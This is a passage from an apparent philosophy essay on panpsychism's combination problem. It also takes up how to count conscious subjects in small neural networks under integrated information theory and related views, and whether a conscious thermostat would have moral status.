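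Coleman uses water to explain what he means by combination. When two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom form a molecule, they change by sharing electrons, but all three still exist, and removing any of them destroys the molecule. He then imagines two subjects, Red, who experiences only red, and Blue, who experiences only blue, who are supposed to combine into a third, Ub, who experiences both colours. For Red's point of view to be part of Ub's, Ub would have to experience only red, because that is what it is like to be Red. For Blue's to be part of it too, Ub would also have to experience only blue. Nobody could do both at once, so Coleman concludes that Ub experiences red without having Red's point of view.

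Coleman's argument depends on the words "and nothing else". A map of France shows only France, but a map of Europe can include everything on the French map without showing only France. Similarly, the absence of blue may be a limit on what Red experiences rather than something Ub would also have to experience. Coleman also argues that Red could disappear without Ub noticing, as long as her colour remained. But a panpsychist who thinks the colour is Red's own experience can deny that it would remain without her.

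Coleman's solution is to give up small subjects but keep qualities, which he thinks can combine quite easily. For example, red and blue paint make purple, and the flavours in a meal combine into an overall taste. Coleman's *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism* proposes that the world ultimately consists of qualities like the ones we experience, except that nobody experiences them. Chalmers calls this view panqualityism. It isn't quite panpsychism, because it doesn't attribute experiences to particles.

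Panqualityists avoid the problem of how subjects combine, but they still have to explain how anyone comes to experience a quality. Coleman explains this by the roles that states play in the brain. Chalmers objects that we can imagine a state playing any such role without anyone being aware of anything. He and many panpsychists reject functionalism about experience for the same reason.

Coleman could reply that he requires less of these roles than other functionalists do, because they only have to make us aware of red, not produce the redness as well. This helps if the redness was the difficult part to explain. But a red that nobody sees will not help someone who is most puzzled that there is anything it is like to see red.

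On this view, a rock is presumably full of qualities that nobody experiences. Whether a thermostat is aware of anything depends on what awareness requires. If a quality only has to affect another part of the system, the thermostat may be aware of something, since its sensor affects its switch. If the system has to represent its own states, as higher-order theorists think, the thermostat isn't aware of anything. So panqualityists still have to settle the disagreement over whether very simple processes are enough for experience.

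The writer Annaka Harris would drop large subjects as well, and say that there is only consciousness and its contents. But as Chalmers says of similar views, your experiences would still belong to one stream and mine to another. We would then have to explain how several streams could combine into a new one, which may be no easier than explaining how subjects combine.

### Experiences with more than one owner

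Roelofs rejects the assumption that an experience can belong to only one subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with a 40-pound office chair made of a 20-pound base and a 20-pound seat. The total isn't 80 pounds, because the weight of the chair just is the weight of its parts. In the same way, an experience might belong both to part of a brain and to the whole person. The person would then have the original hundred feelings, without needing a hundred-and-first.

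Nothing in our own experience counts against this. Suppose that when you see a red square, part of your brain experiences the red on its own. Mendelovici points out that you could not notice this, because you would still experience the red and the square together.

But wholes don't share all the properties of their parts. A chair's weight includes its seat's weight, but the chair isn't flat just because its seat is flat. We need a reason to think experience is like weight in this respect. Roelofs suggests that wholes generally share at least certain key physical properties with their parts. Some philosophers also think that a whole is almost the same thing as its parts taken together. If they are right, and experience is one of the shared properties, a zombie with conscious particles would be as impossible as a chair that weighed less than its seat.

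Chalmers objects that such zombies still seem conceivable. Someone who finds them conceivable will conclude that wholes don't automatically share the experiences of their parts. Panpsychists could suppose instead that a law of nature makes wholes share them, but then the particles' experiences wouldn't be enough on their own to give the whole experience.

Sharing doesn't explain why a person's experiences are unified, either, so Roelofs also needs an account of unity. Suppose a couple is sitting side by side on a train, watching different films. If the couple shares its members' experiences, it has an experience of each film, but nobody experiences both films together. A brain might have the experiences of billions of particles in this loose sense without anyone seeing a chessboard.

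Roelofs discusses two versions of the idea. In one, every whole, including a rock or a thermostat, has the experiences of its parts. A thermostat would then have its particles' experiences just as it has their weight, whether it was working or broken. In the other, a whole has its parts' experiences only if the parts meet further conditions, such as being related in the right way, so whether a thermostat qualified would depend on those conditions.

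### A new subject and what it does

Emergent panpsychists accept that the hundred-and-first feeling is new. On their view, laws of nature bring a new subject into existence when particles are arranged in certain ways. Since the new subject doesn't consist of the old ones, they don't have to explain how the old ones combine.

Chalmers thinks this view makes it hard to see what the new subject does. Suppose you touch a hot pan and pull your hand away. Physics can in principle trace a complete series of causes from the hot pan to the movement of your arm. If your pain is the inner nature of some of the particles involved, it is one of those causes. But if it is something extra, it either has no effects, causes what the particles were already causing, or makes particles move in ways that physics doesn't predict. Dualists have the same difficulty, and avoiding it was one of the main attractions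 of panpsychism.

Some emergent panpsychists accept that the new subject changes how particles move. Gregg Rosenberg, for example, thinks large subjects slightly influence the smaller things they emerge from. Goff points out that we could then search for these subjects by looking for systems whose behaviour we can't predict from that of their parts. Critics say that neuroscience and cell biology have found no sign of this in brains. Their evidence isn't conclusive, because no one can calculate what a whole brain will do from what its particles do.

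Engineers can, however, predict what a thermostat will do from how its sensor and switch behave separately. So if new subjects make a physical difference, a thermostat almost certainly isn't one. If they make no difference, we would have to know which law produces them, and no experiment on a thermostat could tell us. Chalmers notes that we can understand integrated information theory as proposing such a law. Under that law, a loop of two units could be a new subject, but a heap of sand could not.

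Emergent panpsychists also lose much of Strawson's argument for panpsychism, which relied on the claim that we must be able to understand how experience arises. They can reply that it is easier to see how a new experience could come from other experiences than from no experience. Hedda Hassel Mørch argues that this process is partly intelligible. She and William Seager hold that small subjects fuse into a large one and no longer exist separately. A fused brain, or the fused part of a brain, would contain one subject, while a rock whose particles hadn't fused would contain a vast number of tiny ones.

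Fusion avoids the difficulty of fitting Red's point of view inside Ub's, but Coleman thinks it leads back to unexplained emergence. When gold ingots melt into a single lump, we can explain the lump's mass by adding up the masses of the ingots, but points of view don't add up into a larger one in this way.

Seager compares fusion to quantum entanglement, in which two particles in a sense stop being separate fundamental things. Chalmers thinks this idea deserves close attention, but there doesn't seem to be stable entanglement across a whole brain, and an ordinary thermostat seems no more likely to have it.

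### One universal subject

On the constitutive version of cosmopsychism, the universe is a conscious subject, and facts about people's experiences depend on facts about its experience. Cosmopsychists don't have to explain how small subjects combine to form a larger one, but they must explain how a single subject could give rise to many. Miri Albahari calls this the decombination problem.

Chalmers thinks this is just as hard as the original problem. We can conceive of a conscious universe in which nothing smaller is conscious, just as we can conceive of conscious particles that don't form a conscious person. We also need to explain why experiences are private. If the universe feels your toothache, it presumably feels everyone else's too, yet you feel only your own. Saying that each of us is the universe doesn't help, because then you and I would be the same subject and have the same experiences.

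The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways cosmopsychists have tried to make the problem easier. Itay Shani accepts that one subject's existence can't depend entirely on facts about another, and offers a partial explanation in which organisms owe their capacity for experience, and the fact that they have a perspective, to the universe. Goff argues that cosmopsychists, unlike panpsychists who start with particles, don't have to analyse a person's consciousness in terms of anything more basic. This makes the task less demanding, but it doesn't explain why there should be any smaller subjects.

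Cosmopsychism also doesn't specify which things within the universe are subjects. Shani applies his account to organisms, and a cosmopsychist who includes only organisms can deny that thermostats have experiences. But that restriction doesn't follow from the claim that the universe is conscious.

### Does everyone have a combination problem?

Mendelovici argues that panpsychists aren't the only ones who have to explain how mental things combine. When you see a red square, you experience the red as filling the square, which is more than experiencing red and experiencing a square. Similarly, thinking that Lisa loves Sally involves more than thinking of Lisa, Sally and love, because you could think of all three while thinking that Sally loves Lisa. In both cases, several mental things seem to form a new one that is more than a list of them.

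Mendelovici says that nobody can explain how mental combination happens. Since it does happen, she argues, there must be important facts about it that we don't know. Knowing them might also help us understand how the experiences of particles make up ours, so she thinks it is too early to rule that out.

Seeing a red square involves only one subject, whereas panpsychists have to combine many. Mendelovici replies that a subject may just be a set of unified experiences, in which case unifying the experiences of particles automatically creates a new subject. But the particles are also supposed to go on having their own experiences, while your experience of red doesn't seem to belong to anyone but you. She says that panpsychists can deny either claim. They can say that small subjects stop existing separately when they combine, as Seager does, or that the parts of your experience also exist on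 their own, as Roelofs suggests.

So the problem about subjects is the same for everyone only if panpsychists adopt one of these views, each of which has its own difficulties. Other theorists can also say that the brain processes colour and shape unconsciously and then produces a single experience of a red square, so that no separate experiences have to combine. Mendelovici considers a similar view, in which the red and the square are only aspects of one experience. She replies that panpsychists could also treat large experiences as basic. But they would then no longer be explaining our experiences in terms of smaller ones, which was much of panpsychism's appeal.

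Mendelovici is less sure that everyone shares the problem about qualities. If an experience of red has no simpler experiences as parts, it is hard to see how it could be a combination of them. She compares this to learning to taste wine. An experienced taster notices flavours that a beginner can't, and the new experiences seem to build on the old ones. But the taster's earlier experiences may only have helped cause the later ones, whereas the experiences of particles are supposed to be what our experiences consist of.

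Physicalists could also appeal to facts we don't know. Mendelovici thinks this is less plausible, because we know enough about physical facts to see that they explain only structure and behaviour. However, Coleman would say that we know enough about subjects to see that they can't combine. If panpsychists reply that subjects may have a hidden nature, physicalists can say the same of matter.

Even if Mendelovici is right, her argument gives no particular reason to think that thermostats have experiences. All her examples of combination come from creatures with brains. If we don't know how experiences combine in those creatures, we can't say whether the same thing happens in a thermostat.

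### When do small subjects form a large one?

Most people would say that particles form a subject only when they make up an organism, or perhaps only a brain. Goff thinks constitutive panpsychists should be wary of this answer, because organisms have vague beginnings and ends. For example, there is no exact moment when a sperm and an egg become a zygote. If subjects and organisms always began together, there would be times when it was neither true nor false that a subject existed.

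Like Chalmers, Goff doubts that "conscious" can be vague the way "bald" is, because panpsychists can't say it has a range of slightly different meanings to choose from. A rule that counted thermostats as conscious but not rocks would face the same difficulty, since a thermostat is assembled gradually and wears out gradually.

The simplest alternatives are that small subjects never form a further subject or that they always do. If they never did, no human would be a subject unless each of us was a single particle. Goff therefore regards "always" as the default for constitutive panpsychists, and suggests that distance could be the relation that bonds small subjects into a further one. Every group of particles would then be a subject, even one made up of your nose, my teeth and the planet Venus.

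This would mean an enormous number of subjects. Ten particles can form 1,013 different groups of two or more (2¹⁰ − 10 − 1), and 100 particles can form about 10³⁰. A thermostat would be a subject, and so would the thermostat without its cover, or half of the thermostat together with a spoon in the next room.

Goff compares his default to the assumption, before anyone had contrary evidence, that light travels infinitely fast. He says zero and infinity are the simplest possible speeds. The simplest answer was wrong, because light has a finite speed. Astronomers could correct that mistake by observation, but we have no comparable way to find out whether half a thermostat and a spoon together have an experience.

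A rule for which groups of particles are subjects can also be precise without being as simple as "always" or "never". Integrated information theory has such a rule. So even if consciousness can't be vague, panpsychists don't have to conclude that every group of particles is a subject, though they do have to justify the rule they choose.

The table shows what each answer seems to imply for a rock and a thermostat. Most of the entries are inferences, because the philosophers who proposed these answers were mainly trying to explain human experience.

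| Answer | Is a rock a subject? | Is a thermostat a subject? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal bonding by distance | Yes | Yes | Whether every group of particles counts |
| Qualities without small subjects | Probably not | Unclear | What it takes to be aware of a quality |
| Every whole shares its parts' experiences | Yes, in a loose sense | Yes, in a loose sense | Whether sharing without unity is enough |
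| Only some wholes share their parts' experiences | Unclear | Unclear | The conditions for sharing |
| New subjects that affect matter | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Whether the parts explain all the behaviour |
| New subjects without effects | Unclear | Unclear | The law that produces them |
| Fusion | Probably not, though its particles are | Probably not, though its particles are | Whether the small subjects have fused |
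| One universal subject | Unclear | Unclear | How the universal subject gives rise to smaller ones |

Unlike a rock, a thermostat has a sensor that controls a switch. This matters to whether it is conscious only if a panpsychist adds a principle about awareness, causal organisation or something similar.

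## Which parts of a network count as a subject

Theorists who base experience on computation or causal structure have to explain which groups of parts have an experience, though they don't have to add up the experiences of particles. A brain contains an enormous number of groups of parts. If a few neurons can be conscious on their own, it isn't obvious why they should stop being conscious inside a head, or how their experience relates to that of the whole brain.

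### Joining two small networks

Herzog and colleagues imagine connecting two separate three-neuron systems, each with its own consciousness. The result might be a single consciousness. The original two might remain, much as some researchers think a patient has two consciousnesses after surgeons cut the connection between the halves of the brain. Or new groups of neurons might form, each with its own small consciousness.

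The number of subjects in a network depends on which groups of neurons we count. Suppose there are two systems of three neurons, and each neuron excites the other two in its system. If any group of neurons linked in loops is a subject, each system contains four subjects (three pairs and the trio), for a total of eight. We then add a two-way connection between a neuron in one system and a neuron in the other. Every group that includes both of those neurons is linked in loops, whichever of the other four neurons it also includes, so the connection adds 2⁴ = 16 subjects and raises the total to 24.

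Anyone who holds that loops are sufficient for experience, and adds nothing else, seems committed to counting all 24 groups as subjects, because each group has loops. A theorist could add that only the largest group counts, in which case the connection turns two subjects into one. This new principle would need its own justification.

### 511 candidates

Herzog and colleagues designed a network of nine neurons in three clusters of three. Each neuron can be in a group or out of it, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible groups. All but the empty group are candidates for being a subject, which leaves 511. Nine of these are single neurons, and the other 502 have two or more.

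Without connections between the clusters, only 12 groups would be linked in loops, four in each cluster. If every neuron also had a two-way connection, however weak, to every neuron in the other clusters, all 502 groups would be linked in loops. So under the loop rule, weak connections matter as much as strong ones.

According to what Doerig and colleagues call the large network argument, if networks of fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, a brain may contain billions of conscious subsystems. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, enough to form more than nine billion groups of nine without overlap. If groups of any size can overlap, the number of possible groups has about 26 billion digits. A theorist who accepts conscious small networks must therefore either give a non-arbitrary rule for which subsystem is conscious or deny that consciousness is unified.

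They think global workspace theory faces the same problem, because billions of subsystems in the brain have the kind of workspace it describes. A workspace theorist could reply that only a broadcast to the whole brain is truly global. But this assumes that the brain is the relevant whole, which is part of what we wanted the theory to explain.

Doerig and colleagues mention Moutoussis and Zeki, who argued in 1997 that one brain may hold several consciousnesses at once, because people perceive colour and motion at different moments. This evidence seems weak, since a single subject could become aware of the colour first and the motion slightly later, just as one person sees lightning before hearing thunder.

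But our own experience doesn't show that there is only one subject in each head, either. We notice that the things we see and hear come together in one experience. If nine neurons at the back of the brain had a faint experience of their own, we wouldn't notice it, and they couldn't tell anyone about it. So the large network argument shows only that someone who thinks small networks are conscious has to accept a great many subjects or find a principled way to exclude them.

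Large groups of neurons are harder to accept as subjects than small ones. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and leaving out any one of them gives a network that could do almost everything the whole brain does. If all these networks were subjects, billions of them would be having almost exactly the experience you are having now.

### Keeping only the peaks

Integrated information theory prevents this with its exclusion rule, under which only the most integrated of several overlapping candidates is a subject.

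To apply the rule to the nine neurons, we would calculate a value for each of the 511 groups. Suppose one of the clusters has the highest value. The rule then excludes every other group that contains any of its three neurons, which leaves 63 groups. If the second cluster has the highest value among these, seven groups remain, and if the third cluster has the highest value among those seven, none remain. The network then contains three subjects. The rule could never give more than nine subjects, since no two can share a neuron.

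Tononi and Koch describe a similar case, in which five small systems each have an integrated information value of 0.19 and the larger system they form has a value of 0.03, so they count five subjects, not six. They apply the same reasoning to two people having a conversation. The two brains affect each other, so together they have some integrated information, but far less than either has alone, and there is no third subject made up of both. For the same reason, they think the United States has no experience of its own.

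Doerig and colleagues object that a system's value is never lower than that of any of its parts, so the universe would have the highest value and might be the only conscious thing. The example with the five small systems contradicts this, because the whole has a much lower value than its parts. Their request for a more precise account of how to compare large systems is better justified. They point out that the objects in a galaxy affect each other through gravity, so a galaxy also has some integrated information, and nobody can calculate how much.

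Tononi and Koch give two reasons for exclusion. The first is that experience has definite contents. Someone looking at their legs on the bed doesn't have a second experience of the same scene without colour, or a third that includes an alarm they aren't hearing. Likewise, if each moment of their experience lasts about a tenth of a second, they don't also have a faster stream of experience in which each moment lasts a microsecond.

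This is a good description of what one subject experiences, but we can't tell from it whether there are other subjects. If part of the person's brain had a colourless experience of the bed, that experience would belong to the part, and the person wouldn't find it by introspection.

The second reason is that if subjects overlapped, we would be counting causes more than once. Tononi and Koch don't think a neuron that makes a certain difference as part of one system can make the same difference again as part of another. But we often credit the same event to both a part and a whole. When a striker scores, we credit the goal to her and to her team, and the score still goes up by only one. Crediting both is a mistake only if we add the two together. So this reason doesn't seem to rule out overlapping subjects either, although it may be a reason not to add up their experiences as if they were separate.

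### How a change outside can end a subject

Exclusion has the strange consequence that a set of units can stop being a subject because of a change outside it. In the earlier three-unit example, a pair of units was the subject because it had a value of 0.17, against 0.13 for all three. Suppose the third unit starts to respond more reliably to the pair, and this raises the value for all three to 0.18 while the pair's own value stays at 0.17. The pair is then no longer a subject, even though its two units are in the same states and affect each other as they did before.

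Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, a paper on computational theories of mind, applies this to people. If a human brain were part of a larger system with a higher value, the person's consciousness would "wink out" and appear in the larger system instead. Anyone who accepts the theory therefore has to be confident that no larger system, such as a city or the universe, has a higher value than the brains in it. If surgeons gradually connected two people's brains, the value for both brains together would at some point exceed the value for either one, and a single subject would replace the original two.

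Tononi and Koch accept the same sort of jump in the other direction. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain. They predict that if these fibres gradually became less effective, a tiny further reduction would at some point split one experience into two. This would be hard to confirm, because a tiny reduction in the signals between the halves should make only a tiny difference to what the person says and does. Percy makes the related objection that being the most integrated candidate gives a system no effects beyond those its parts already have, so it is unclear what causal role the resulting consciousness could play.

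Hedda Hassel Mørch has raised the worry that, under exclusion, experience would not be intrinsic. We normally think that whether something is in pain depends on the thing itself. A drug can end a person's pain, but only by changing what happens inside them. Under exclusion, the pain could end without any change inside the person. This is especially awkward for a theory that starts from the idea that experience exists for the subject who has it.

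A supporter can reply that by "intrinsic" Tononi and Koch mean only that an experience exists from its own perspective and doesn't depend on an outside observer. Which system has the highest value depends on the surroundings but not on an observer. This makes the theory consistent, but doesn't make it much easier to believe that new connections elsewhere could end a person's inner life.

Rejecting integrated information theory is not enough to avoid the difficulty. Suppose a small network would be a subject on its own, but isn't one when it is part of a larger subject. If joining the larger network can leave what happens inside the small one unchanged, then whether the small network has experiences depends on what surrounds it. To avoid this conclusion, we have to accept that some subjects overlap, deny that the small network would be conscious on its own, or hold that becoming part of a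 subject always changes what happens inside a thing.

### One object with two minds

Chalmers counts minds by computation, not by physical object. He argues that a computer running two sufficiently complex programs would have two minds, and suggests that each mind belongs to a pair: a physical system and an automaton that the system implements. The two minds can share hardware because their automata are different.

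Chalmers uses this to answer Searle's Chinese room argument. The brain of the man who follows the rule book implements one automaton. The marks on paper implement another, because each mark leads to further marks in a lawful way, even though the man does the writing. Chalmers therefore expects two minds, and the man's failure to understand Chinese is not evidence of whether the second mind understands it.

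Counting pairs of systems and automata may give the wrong number of minds. Suppose a computer runs two copies of the same program, and each copy talks to a different person. If running the program is enough for a mind, we would expect two minds, but there is only one pair because both copies involve the same computer and the same automaton. Chalmers could solve this by also specifying which parts of the computer implement each copy, but he would then have to decide which sets of parts to count, as we did with the nine neurons.

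An object can also implement several automata that differ only in detail. A brain presumably implements one whose parts are neurons and a finer one whose parts are molecules, and it would be odd for the brain to have a separate mind for each. Chalmers mentions a principle that would help. If two automata would both produce a creature's behaviour, and the more detailed one implements the simpler one, the creature's mind depends on the simpler one.

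This removes many duplicates, but not all of them. Suppose a brain has three neurons that do the same job, and any two would be enough. There are three ways to leave one out, so three equally simple automata would produce the same behaviour. The principle doesn't favour any of them, and it is hard to believe that a spare neuron gives the brain three minds.

Which parts of a very small network count as subjects depends mainly on which automata are enough for a mind. Chalmers's account of implementation doesn't settle this. The nine neurons contain no subjects if only very complex automata are enough, but a great many if two-state automata are.

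### Minds inside minds

Tomasik attributes consciousness to a brain, its parts and the larger systems it belongs to, so he doesn't try to reduce the number of subjects. A brain's activity is a step in what a population does, just as a neuron's firing is a step in what the brain does. He suggests that smaller systems in the brain might still be conscious in some alien way during dreamless sleep.

On this view, all 511 groups of neurons, including the single neurons, presumably have some degree of consciousness, and asking for the exact number of minds makes little sense. For Tomasik, attributing consciousness to a process is partly a decision about how broadly to use a word, so where one process stops and the next begins would also be partly up to us. Similarly, two people can agree about the height of the sea at every point and still disagree about whether there is one wave or two.

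This view avoids the problems with exclusion, since a new connection changes what a network does without abruptly ending anyone's experience. But it will not satisfy a realist about experience, who will think that if there is something it is like to be a woman and something it is like to be half of her brain, there are at least two subjects, however we describe them.

The table shows what these approaches imply for the networks in this section. The first two columns of numbers are for the pair of three-neuron systems, before and after we add a single two-way connection. The last column is for the nine neurons, assuming each has at least a weak connection to every other.

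| What counts as a subject | Two separate systems | After joining | Nine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every group linked in loops | 8 | 24 | 502 |
| Only the largest group linked in loops | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only peaks of integrated information | 2 | 2, or 1 if the whole has the highest value | 3 |
| Pairs of a system and an automaton | Depends on which automata are enough | Depends on which automata are enough | Depends on which automata are enough |
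| Every physical process, to some degree | 63 | 63 | 511 |

(The third row assumes that each trio has a higher value than any smaller group in it. The last row is an inference from Tomasik's view, and counts every non-empty group of neurons once.)

### Where a subject ends

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, distinguish two easily confused questions. The binding problem is how activity in billions of separate neurons can form a single point of view. The boundary problem is why that point of view has a hard edge, and why the edge is where it seems to be, around something the size of a brain rather than a cell or a city. They credit Gregg Rosenberg with first setting out the boundary problem in detail, in 1998.

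A theory could explain how separate parts form one subject without explaining where that subject ends. Suppose two things belong to the same subject whenever they affect each other. This would explain how neurons on opposite sides of the brain can contribute to one experience. But the brain also affects the lungs, which affect the air in the room, so the subject would include more or less everything.

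Percy argues that theories based on computation are especially vulnerable to the boundary problem. Engineers decide where a computer ends by choosing which causes to ignore. The clockwork moves the hands of a grandfather clock, but dust and nearby electrical equipment also affect them slightly. We ignore those influences because they are too small to matter for telling the time.

He also imagines a laptop that displays a maths question, and a robot that reads the screen and speaks the answer to a blind user. The computation runs from the keyboard to the robot's voice for that user, but it may end at the laptop for someone who can see the screen. Both descriptions are accurate, and nothing in the physics determines where the computation ends. This doesn't matter for arithmetic, but it's a serious problem if the computation is supposed to have an experience, because a subject's existence shouldn't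 depend on who is using the system.

Percy considers three ways for a computational theorist to respond. The first is to look for a sharp boundary in the physical material. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that the topology of the brain's electromagnetic field might provide one. Topological features are either present or absent, just as a piece of string either forms a closed loop or doesn't, so they could in principle mark such a boundary, while differences in strength could not.

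*Fields or firings?* defends the related idea that the brain's electromagnetic fields affect how it works and may be the main seat of consciousness. If the fields were a mere by-product, like the sound of a train's whistle, changing them shouldn't affect consciousness, but magnetic and electrical stimulation of the brain does. This is weak support, because stimulation also changes which neurons fire, which might explain the change in experience. Even if the fields matter, we would need further evidence that their topology determines where a subject ends. Percy himself says that the physical candidates all need more modelling and experiments.

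Requiring subjects to have a physical boundary also means giving up part of what attracts people to computational theories, because running the right program would no longer be enough to create a subject. A computer can simulate a magnetic field or two entangled particles as accurately as we like without containing either.

The second response is to count only causes of one physical kind, such as electrical ones. A subject would then end where electrical signals are converted into sound or movement. But a laptop may use electricity in its chips, magnetism in its disk and light in its cables, and we don't normally think its computation stops wherever one is converted into another. Physics also may not divide causes into kinds as neatly as this response requires.

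The third response is to accept every way of drawing the line. If a woman standing in a river is conscious because of a computation in her brain, the system of woman and river also contains that computation, so it counts as conscious too. Choosing the largest system doesn't help, since that would favour the woman with the river over the woman alone. A theorist could instead insist that only the exact computation counts, so that adding a single step removes the consciousness. But brains grow and change without people losing consciousness, so the theorist would have to explain why only some additions remove it.

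Percy recommends the third response, which means accepting all the extra subjects. He thinks our reluctance to accept so many minds may come from an ability that evolved for dealing with people and animals, which could make it a poor guide to what else is conscious. He may be right, but our intuitions could still be correct, and doubts about them are not evidence that the extra subjects exist. We couldn't find out by asking either, because the woman would say "I'm cold" whether she was the only subject there or shared her mouth with another that included the river.

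## Whether a conscious simple system would have moral status

If a thermostat has experiences, it may seem to follow that we can wrong it. The argument is short:

1. Any being that has experiences has moral status.
2. This thermostat has experiences.
3. So this thermostat has moral status.

The conclusion would be hard to accept, because smashing an old thermostat might wrong it, and so might opening a window in winter. People who accept the second premise can avoid the conclusion by rejecting the first. Others are so sure thermostats don't matter morally that they reject the second premise.

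### Vulcans and blobs

Chalmers is sympathetic to the first premise. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, he distinguishes two views called "sentientism". On the first, a being has moral status if and only if it can have experiences of any kind. On the second, it must be able to have experiences with valence, such as pleasure or pain. He is sympathetic to the first view and thinks the second is almost obviously false.

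Chalmers's main example is a philosophical Vulcan, a more extreme version of the Vulcans in *Star Trek*. Philosophical Vulcans consciously perceive, think and act, and may have goals such as advancing science, but they never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. Chalmers asks whether it would be acceptable to kill one to save yourself an hour's drive. He thinks this would be monstrous, and about as bad as killing a human.

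Chalmers also has an argument for people who don't share this reaction. It concerns someone whose pleasures and pains are all extremely faint. If she matters as much as anyone else, it is hard to see why losing the last trace of feeling would make a huge difference. If she matters only a fraction as much, then people with a narrow emotional range matter less than others, which he also finds monstrous.

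This is a good case against requiring valence for moral status, but it gives little support to the idea that a conscious thermostat would have moral status. A Vulcan has thoughts, projects and opinions about what is worth doing. A conscious thermostat would be more like the blob that the philosopher Declan Smithies describes, which sits on the ocean floor and occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. Smithies thinks the blob clearly has no moral status, since we can't make its life go better or worse.

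Chalmers is less sure. He is somewhat inclined to give the blob partial moral status, so that it would matter, but less than a human does. But he says this intuition is much weaker than his intuition about Vulcans, and that if he had to exclude blobs, he would limit moral status to beings that consciously feel, think or act. So he is least confident of the first premise in cases that resemble a thermostat.

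### Nothing to gain or lose

Many philosophers think moral status depends on valence. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* cites Peter Singer, Christine Korsgaard and Martha Nussbaum as examples of philosophers who closely link the two. The view is attractive because we can harm or benefit a being only if we can make things go worse or better for it, and pain and pleasure are the clearest ways for things to go badly or well.

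Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*, discuss a subject called Grey, who can only ever see a still, uniform grey field that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Although it seems that nothing could be good or bad for Grey, they point out that some philosophers think knowledge is good for whoever has it, even without pleasure, and that some also think certain experiences are a kind of knowledge. If both views are right, Grey benefits from seeing grey.

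This seems a weak reason to care about Grey. We value knowledge partly because we are curious, or can use it, or would miss it, and none of these reasons applies to him. Smithies appeals to Peter Railton's principle that something can be good for a person only if they would find it at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. Chalmers is not inclined to accept the principle, and adds that a sufficiently rational blob would like its experience anyway. But a blob that could reason about its experience would be a very different creature, and what was good for it might not be good for the original blob.

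People can also have a sensation without minding it. Muehlhauser mentions pain asymbolia, a condition in which people report that pain signals don't bother them at all. He imagines a life in which he is aware of everything, pursues goals and knows whether he has achieved them, but never feels good or bad about any of it. He is unsure, but guesses that such a life would have no moral value. The condition suggests that even if a thermostat felt cold, we would need a further reason to think it disliked the feeling.

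### Could a three-degree gap feel bad?

Suppose a thermostat's set point is 20 °C and its sensor reads 17 °C. The circuit subtracts the reading from the set point, and the resulting error signal of 3 turns on the heater. As the room warms, the signal falls to 0 and the heater stops. Suppose also that there is something it is like for the thermostat to have this signal.

The gap might feel bad, as being chilly does. It might feel good, like looking forward to dinner, with the pleasure fading as the gap closes. Or it might be neutral, like Grey's view of his grey field. The circuit works the same way in all three cases, so we couldn't find out which is right by examining it. The sign of the number doesn't help either, because another engineer could subtract the set point from the reading, get −3, and make the heater come on for negative numbers.

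A functionalist would answer that we should look at what a state does, because that is what makes it unpleasant. Pain makes an animal act to get rid of it, and a gap between the room's temperature and the set temperature makes a thermostat do the same. On this view, the gap is also unpleasant, if only slightly.

This gives us a reason to prefer "bad" to "good", but a system can act to get rid of something without finding it unpleasant. Someone doing a jigsaw keeps reducing the number of loose pieces and may be glad to have plenty left. A marble on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom wherever we release it, and few people would say it dislikes the slope. Chalmers also cites neuroscientists who think the brain has separate systems for wanting and liking, and that either can work without the other.

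The functionalist can describe the role of unpleasantness more fully. In animals, pain also takes over attention, interrupts other activities and teaches the animal to avoid its cause. This account is much more believable than the simple one, which seems to apply to the marble. But it excludes the thermostat, whose error signal does none of these things.

Panpsychists have another way to argue for valence. Gottlieb and Fischer imagine a woman who falls downstairs and breaks a bone. If her agony consists in the experiences of her particles, and we could in principle deduce it from them, those experiences would seem to need some valence too. Gottlieb and Fischer conclude that electrons plausibly have moral status if this kind of panpsychism is true. Their inference is open to doubt, because a panpsychist who thinks that red is a blend of unfamiliar qualities could say the same about unpleasantness.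 The argument also gives us no reason to care about the thermostat itself, because its electrons would have the same status if it were taken apart.

Gottlieb and Fischer don't think we could act on the conclusion anyway. Electrons repel each other and are attracted to protons. If eels behaved like that, we might infer that they disliked other eels, because we know something about how eels evolved and how their bodies work. We have no similar reasons to infer that electrons dislike each other. When an electron meets a positron, its antiparticle, both are destroyed, but we can't tell whether this deprives the electron of a good future or spares it a bad one.

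The thermostat raises the same practical difficulty. If we don't know whether the three-degree gap feels good or bad to it, we don't know whether opening a window in January harms or benefits it.

### The thermostat's preferences

Perhaps moral status depends on whether a being can get what it wants, however that feels. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues for a view of this kind by imagining Phenumb, who feels nothing when his desires are satisfied or frustrated. We can ask Phenumb which of his projects matter most to him, and it seems right to sympathise when they fail. Carruthers concludes that the basic harm in a frustrated desire is to the person's agency and has nothing to do with feelings.

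Muehlhauser agreed at first, but he now leans towards thinking that Phenumb's experiences don't give him moral status. He compares Phenumb to patients with auto-activation deficit, who report almost no emotion or motivation but can play games if someone prompts them. He imagines one of them, Joan, losing her queen at chess. She could explain that she was now less likely to win, but she would probably feel no disappointment, and his intuition is that nothing bad has happened to her.

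Other philosophers also think agency matters to moral status. Luke Roelofs suggests that a being has moral status if it has conscious states that motivate it, even if those states are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can be enough for moral status, even in a being with no welfare of its own.

Illusionists, who think that phenomenal consciousness seems to exist but doesn't, have a further reason to base moral status on something other than experience. In *Ethics Without Sentience* (2022), Kammerer argues that if materialism about the mind is true, phenomenal consciousness probably has no special importance for ethics. We think pain matters partly because its badness seems obvious when we feel it. If introspection misleads us about what pain is, it may also mislead us about why pain matters. Kammerer defends his view against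 Leonard Dung in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024).

If Kammerer is right, the first premise fails for humans as well as thermostats. Not every illusionist draws this conclusion. Muehlhauser assumes illusionism is true but still starts from his own experience. He says he knows what it is like to cut his hand, and so he doesn't want others to suffer.

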